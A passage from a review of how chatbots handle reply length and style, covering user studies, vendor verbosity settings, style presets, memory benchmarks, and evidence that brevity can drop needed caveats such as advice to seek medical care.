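In PRISM-X, length varied as a side effect of training. Other experiments deliberately change how a chatbot replies, though they often change several things together. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), 24 people put questions to two GPT-4 chatbots on Slack. One chatbot answered immediately. The other first asked up to three, five or seven clarifying questions, with eight participants assigned to each limit. Some of the participants' questions suited a discussion, such as whether a good situation can come out of any bad one, and others needed only a quick answer. People rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

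| Kind of question | Immediate answer | Up to 3 clarifying questions | Up to 5 | Up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to discussion | 3.64 | 3.44 | 3.57 | 4.33 |
| Needs a quick answer | 4.36 | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.17 |

For discussion questions, people were more satisfied when the chatbot asked up to seven clarifying questions first than when it answered immediately (p = 0.041). This result comes from 12 conversations with the slower chatbot and is one of several comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. For quick questions, immediate answers had the highest average satisfaction.

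Participants disagreed about which chatbot was better. On a scale from 1 (the questioning chatbot was much better) to 5 (the direct one was much better), the three groups' average ratings ranged from 1.75 to 2.5, with standard deviations from 0.97 to 1.5. In the groups that faced up to five and up to seven clarifying questions, the ratings vary so much that at least one participant in each must have preferred the direct chatbot. But the participants who explained their answers mostly said that their preference depended on the situation. They wanted a direct answer when they were in a hurry or the question was factual, and a longer exchange when the problem was complicated. One pointed out that the two chatbots had received different kinds of question, and that swapping the questions would have changed the experience. The disagreement may therefore be due as much to what the chatbots were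 asked as to differences between the participants.

This experiment varied the length of the conversation, and the final answer could be short or long in either case. Someone who dislikes answering seven questions may still be happy to read a 400-word answer.

In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026) had 26 people use three versions of GPT-4.1 to plan a trip, choose a phone and assess a claim about a detox diet. An energetic, sociable version wrote the longest replies, a methodical one wrote the shortest, and a neutral one fell in between. No version was best overall, and the one people trusted and would delegate to depended on the task. Participants strongly favoured being able to choose a style or having the assistant adapt.

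Each person used each version once, for a different task. If someone liked the sociable version for the trip and disliked the methodical one for the diet claim, the design can't show whether the cause was the person, the task or the combination. It also can't separate the effect of length from those of warmth and structure, because all three changed together. Most participants were young men who studied or worked in computing, so the sample may have missed much of the variation between people.

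In their review of research on chatbot style, Li and colleagues report that in most of the studies, the better option depended on the request, the circumstances or what the user already knew. For example, the wordier restaurant recommendation mentioned earlier helped people dining with friends, but a follow-up found that it helped only when they knew little about their companion's tastes or habits, or about the companion generally. A chatbot can't infer how well someone knows their companion from a record of which replies that person liked in the past.

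People may also react differently when they use a chatbot than when they only look at its replies. Li and colleagues describe a study in which people who saw screenshots found a formal chatbot more appropriate than a casual one, but only when it asked for their medical history. When people used a live version, the two styles differed only in how warm they seemed. Ratings of isolated replies, which supply most of the data for reward models, may therefore exaggerate the importance of style.

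People who scan long answers may still want them. In a small study in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people who received longer answers to health questions more often reported scanning them for relevant information. When asked about length, though, they tended to say that they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. A system that shortened its replies in response to scanning could remove text that people liked having available.

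How much people write to a chatbot can also be a misleading sign of how much they like it. In *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use* (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2022), 34 people used three scripted chatbots for tracking stress, each for four days. The chatbots' wording was varied to suggest different levels of extraversion, based on evidence that extraverts write more and use simpler sentences. Most participants preferred the most extraverted chatbot, but they wrote significantly more words to the introverted one. Similarly, in PRISM-X, the model that people rated or ranked highest was the one they spoke to first or engaged with most in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

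## Verbosity settings, style presets and memory in deployed systems

Chatbot companies mostly leave it to users to say how they want replies written. Users can pick a preset style, write an instruction that applies to every conversation, or correct the chatbot and rely on its memory. Developers who build products on a model can also send a setting with each request. Apart from memory, these are the main controls in late 2026:

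| Control | Who sets it | Values | What it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's verbosity parameter | Developers | Low, medium (default) or high | Length and detail | Not documented |
| ChatGPT's personalities | Users | Default, Efficient and five others | Tone; Efficient also changes length and detail | Not documented |
| ChatGPT's characteristics | Users | More or less warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis | Tone and format | Not documented |
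| ChatGPT's custom instructions | Users | Up to 1,500 characters of text | Whatever the user asks for | Added instructions, plus training on how people use them |
| Claude's styles | Users | Formal, Concise, Explanatory or custom (on their way out) | Tone, length and detail | Not documented for the presets |
| Claude's preferences and project instructions | Users | Text | Whatever the user asks for | Added instructions |
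| Gemini's saved instructions | Users | Text | Whatever the user asks for | Added instructions |
| Alexa's Brief Mode | Users | On or off | Length of spoken confirmations | A tone replaces some spoken replies |

None of the ready-made options is specifically about hedging. A user who wants more caveats, or fewer, has to ask for that in writing.

### OpenAI's verbosity parameter

OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes the verbosity parameter as a hint that makes replies more or less expansive without changing the prompt. In the guide's first example, a small GPT-5 model wrote a poem about a boy and his dog at each level, using 560 output tokens at low, 849 at medium and 1,288 at high. The poems have about 190, 425 and 740 words, so the longest has nearly four times as many words as the shortest but used only 2.3 times as many tokens. At a typical 1.3 tokens per word, each total includes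 about 300 tokens that don't appear in the poem, presumably hidden reasoning. If so, the setting made the reply much longer with little change in the amount of reasoning.

The second example asked for a program that sorts a million random numbers. At the low setting, the model returned a plain script. At medium, it added notes on memory use and a check that the sorting had worked. At high, it added command-line options and a second sorting method. The parameter changes detail along with length, and in code it can change what the program does. A programmer who wants less commentary might not want a simpler program. OpenAI concludes that the parameter reliably scales length and depth while preserving correctness, but the guide's evidence is one poem and one program at each level, with no test of accuracy.

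OpenAI has not explained how the parameter works. In a thread on its developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, one user complained that the low setting had no effect. A reply claimed that the parameter is added to the model's hidden instructions as a desired verbosity score from 1 to 10, with low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 5. If that is right, low and medium are only one step apart, which might explain the complaint. Such an instruction would probably still depend on training the model to link each score to a length, as attribute-conditioned methods do.

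OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the guide to its current models, does not list the verbosity parameter among their settings. It warns developers that GPT-6 Astra, the most capable of these models, "tends toward detailed, formatted responses", and advises them to describe the style they want in the prompt. One of its sample prompts tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings or disclaimers about hypothetical risks. That prompt is mainly meant to stop the model from pausing for approval during long tasks, but a developer who copied it into a chatbot could also remove caveats that users need.

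### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort controls how much work a model does before it replies, such as planning, trying an approach and checking the result. OpenAI's levels run from none or low up to max, depending on the model. In principle, effort and verbosity are independent. For example, a tax question may need a lot of reasoning but only a one-line answer.

According to Anthropic, Claude's effort setting affects every token the model writes, including its thinking and the text of its reply. Most Claude models default to high effort, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. Anthropic tells users of the Claude app that lower effort means briefer thinking and fewer checks. Someone who lowers it to get shorter replies may therefore also get less reliable ones, and would do better to ask for brevity in the prompt. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* reports that the system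 writes the effort value into the prompt, so the setting seems to work at least partly as an instruction.

### Presets and written instructions

ChatGPT's preset for short answers is the Efficient personality. OpenAI describes it as concise and plain, with a direct answer first and brief reasoning or steps afterwards. In OpenAI's sample replies to "Do ants farm fungi?", the Default answer has 78 words and the Efficient one has 37. Both explain that the ants grow a fungus on plant material and eat it, but only the Default answer mentions that they weed the fungus and protect it from pests.

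The Efficient preset also changes tone. In another sample, a user worries because someone read their message an hour ago and hasn't replied. The Default reply begins by reassuring them that the worry is normal. The Efficient reply says they are assuming intent from silence and can't conclude anything without more data. Brevity and coolness also appeared together when researchers grouped people's written wishes in PRISM-X, but the combination doesn't suit someone who wants short, kind answers.

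That user could try adding warmth through ChatGPT's characteristics, which work alongside the personality. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* mentions brevity in its introduction but lists no control for length. Turning down warmth or enthusiasm is supposed to leave a reply equally long and complete. Neither the personality nor the characteristics have much effect on the things people ask ChatGPT to produce. OpenAI notes that an email draft or a piece of code follows the user's request instead of the selected personality, so in two of the three coding samples the Efficient reply simply has no introduction.

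Custom instructions are more flexible. OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) suggests using them for tone, level of detail and areas of focus. They are available on every plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the company uses data on them to improve its models, for example by teaching the models to follow such instructions "without overdoing it". So even a control that consists of added text depends partly on training. The presets may work similarly. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* compares them to the instructions that developers write to control verbosity and structure, but it doesn't say that OpenAI builds them that way.

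Anthropic is replacing its style presets with written instructions. Its *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style* introduced three presets: Formal, Concise ("shorter and more direct responses") and Explanatory, for learning new concepts. All three will disappear, along with the styles menu, according to its *Styles are moving to skills*. Styles that users wrote themselves become skills, which are stored instructions that a user calls up by typing a command. The converted skills are off until the user enables them. Someone who relied on Concise can write a skill or put the request in their general instructions for Claude. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features* also describes instructions that apply only within one project, so a user could ask for brevity only in a coding project.

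Google's Gemini app similarly lets users save written instructions that apply across their chats. Voice assistants have had a cruder control for longer. In 2018, Amazon introduced Brief Mode, in which Alexa answers some commands with a short tone instead of "OK". This saves time when the user can see that a light has come on, but it may work less well for a timer, where the user wants to know whether Alexa heard fifteen minutes or fifty. Li and colleagues report that people in the voice-assistant study by Haas and colleagues found bare confirmations least helpful for timers and reminders.

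### How many people use these controls

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published what share of users change any of these settings, or how much the average reply shortens when they do, so the available evidence is anecdotal. In *AI chat verbosity*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, Rob5 asked for a slider because a written rule to keep replies short didn't seem to work. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that rules can help but don't guarantee short replies, since training drives much of this behaviour, and encouraged him to give long replies a thumbs-down with a note such as "too verbose". That feedback might eventually shorten the default for everybody, including people who like the current length.

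Usage figures alone would be hard to interpret. If 3% of users chose Efficient, the rest might be content, or might never have opened the menu. A company could find out by showing a length control in the chat window to a random sample of users, then recording how many changed it and how many changed it back.

In the 60/40 example from the theory section, if a tenth of the users who prefer short replies use a setting to switch away from a long default, the share of satisfied choices across all users rises by 0.4 × 0.1 × 80, or about 3 percentage points. A quarter of those users would have to switch for the setting to match the 8-point gain of a learned system with 70% accuracy.

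### Memory

Memory could help people who never open a settings menu. A product with memory uses information from past conversations in later ones, so someone who keeps asking for shorter answers might eventually get them without asking. Since August 2026, Claude has listed everything it remembers by topic, and users can edit or delete any item, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans. In ChatGPT, a saved memory that conflicts with the selected personality may override it.

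Li and colleagues tested memory systems with MemPABench (October 2026), which covers 14 preferences about how an assistant behaves, each with a separate value for work and for personal life. The preferences include verbosity, which is either Terse or Detailed, and the expression of uncertainty. Four simulated users, modelled on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, used an assistant in 99 sessions over four fictional months. The researchers renamed the characters so that a model couldn't guess their preferences from what it had read about the shows. In 94 sessions, users revealed their preferences only by reacting to what the assistant did. In the other five, something went wrong and the user changed one preference as a result.

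The assistant then faced short test sessions in which it had to choose a value for one preference at a time. The researchers ran it with four different language models, and these are the averages:

| Type of memory | Right value chosen | Right at work and in personal life, where the two differ | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Retrieval of past messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
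| Retrieval with Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| Retrieval with MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| One file, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Right value supplied | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choices would be right 45.2% of the time, so the three retrieval systems added nothing detectable to the models' default behaviour. These systems store many separate items and fetch the ones most similar to the user's latest message. A request to book a dentist is much closer to an earlier conversation about dentists than to a complaint that the assistant talks too much. Li and colleagues examined the context the assistant had before choosing and found a usable preference in 7 of 334 cases with retrieval and in 60 of 111 with the file. In the two cases they traced in detail, all three retrieval systems had stored the relevant complaint but failed to fetch it.

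For the file, a language model condenses older conversations into one document, and the assistant reads all of it every time. This raised accuracy by 9.6 points (confidence interval 3.9 to 15.6), but the assistant often applied a preference where it didn't belong. One user asked it, in a personal conversation, to deal with one task at a time. The model recorded this in the file as a general rule, and the assistant usually followed it at work too, where the user wanted all the tasks handled together. A request for short recipes could likewise lead to short answers to medical questions.

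When the researchers supplied the preferred value, the assistant chose it almost every time, but its replies didn't always follow it. For most values, 95% of replies scored at least 4 out of 5 for following the chosen value. For the five hardest values combined, which included Terse, only 60% did. With Terse and two of the others, replies usually failed by saying too much. In one case, the assistant chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section with three reasons.

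The weakness of this evidence is its reliance on only four simulated users. The same language model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, played the users and scored the replies, although a second model checked a sample of the scores. The simulated twins in PRISM-X did not represent individual people well, and these fictional characters may not either. Li and colleagues also did not test the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude. The finding about defaults is probably the most reliable, since it depends least on how realistic the users are.

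### What a shorter reply leaves out

A short reply isn't necessarily worse than a long one. The forty-word answer about rice in the first section kept the advice and the main reason for it. But some answers need more than a short reply allows. MemPABench defines a terse reply as one that gives the answer in its first sentence and adds at most one supporting element, such as background, a caveat or an alternative. Under this definition, a terse reply that needs both a reason and a warning must omit one.

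Brevity can also lower accuracy. A model that does all its reasoning in the visible reply can reason less when it must be brief. Models that reason beforehand should be less affected, but they still need enough words to correct a user's mistake. Someone who asks which antibiotic cures flu needs to be told that antibiotics don't work on viruses, which takes more words than naming a drug. In 2025 Giskard, a company that tests AI models, reported that instructions to be concise made most of the models it tested less factually reliable, and it suggested that good corrections take more words. Those models are now old. Discouraging padding during training may at least partly avoid the problem, as the Qwen3-8B result in the first section suggests.

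Evidence about caveats comes mostly from differences between products, because the length of a model's replies also varies with the surface, the channel through which someone uses it. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four companies' models the same message of about 120 words, from a distressed person injured in a fight over a borrowed possession. They sent it 30 times to each model through a voice app, a text app and the programming interface (API), and recorded whether each reply directed the person to medical care. All the replies in the text app and through the API did.

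| Model family | Median words, API | Median words, voice app | Median words, text app | Voice replies directing the person to care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 276 | 76 | 217 | 25 of 30 |
| Gemini | 45 | 44 | 404 | 25 of 30 |
| GPT | 84 | 113 | 118 | 21 of 30 |
| Grok | 106 | 42 | 388 | 10 of 30 |

A fall from 30 to 25 could just about be chance (p ≈ 0.05), but the falls to 21 and 10 are too large for that. Lee and colleagues argue that length alone doesn't explain the omissions, because GPT's voice and text replies were about equally long. Their figures weaken this argument, because GPT's omissions were concentrated in very short replies. Its voice replies ranged from 16 to 231 words, with a median of 26 words for those without the advice and 140 for those with it. Gemini supports the argument better. Its API replies all gave the advice in 25 to 54 words, while the voice replies that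 left it out had a median of 34 words, which is enough to include it.

The comparison is a limited guide to brevity settings because nobody asked for a short reply, there was only one scenario, and the apps and the API used different versions of the models. Also, between 4 and 22 of each model's 30 voice replies asked whether the person was safe, whereas no API reply did. A direct test would keep the model and interface the same, change only the verbosity setting, and count how many necessary warnings remained.

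There is still a good case for letting people choose short replies. A warning in the fifth paragraph doesn't help a reader who stops at the second. People also know things about their situation that a chatbot doesn't, such as that they are a nurse or are holding a screaming child. Anyone who wants more detail can ask for it, but someone who never hears that two medicines interact has no reason to ask.

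A well-designed short setting would cut introductions, repetition and side issues first, and would keep any caveat that changes what the reader should do. Users can write this rule themselves. *ChatGPT répond trop longuement ?*, on menow.fr, gives a sample instruction that asks for three sentences and at most 120 words for simple questions, but tells ChatGPT to keep any detail that changes the answer's meaning. The article notes that nothing enforces the limit.

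### Settings compared with learned rewards

A setting takes effort once, while a learned reward takes a little effort many times, or none if the system learns from ordinary use. A setting also requires users to know what they want and put it into words. Someone who finds ChatGPT tiresome may not realise that its caveats are the cause, and may choose the Efficient preset when the instruction "stop telling me to consult a professional" would have worked better. Users can choose between replies without knowing why they prefer one, but the earlier examples showed that a system can misread the reason as easily as they can.

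Written instructions are much easier to inspect than an embedding, since a user can read "keep answers under 100 words" and see why the replies are short. Presets are less transparent because users can't see what instructions, if any, Efficient adds. Memory is somewhere between the two in transparency when the product shows what it has stored. ChatGPT users can check how much their settings matter by repeating a question in a temporary chat, which by default ignores memory and custom instructions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT вас не забув*. The visibility of written instructions may partly explain why people in PRISM-X found them more acceptable than systems that infer preferences from behaviour.

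In theory, a user can correct a setting by changing a word, and the next reply should be different. A learned reward may need several new choices from the user before its estimate changes, and the user can't tell how many. But a setting works only as well as the current model follows it, and companies change their models often. OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes in December 2026, and TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone* takes its title from an early user's complaint about the merged version. A stored record of someone's choices could in principle be used to refit a new model, while a carefully worded instruction may need rewriting by trial and error.

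Settings are worst at adapting to context. A single preset applies to recipes, code and questions about chest pain alike, unless the model makes exceptions. A personalised reward model can learn that one person wants short code and long medical answers, given enough of that person's choices about both. Custom instructions can express the same rule from the first day ("be brief about code, thorough about health"), and project instructions can limit a rule to one kind of work. Few people write such rules unprompted. A chatbot with memory could draft one after a few corrections and ask the user to confirm where it applies. This would add one question to the conversation but address the main fault of file-based memory in MemPABench.
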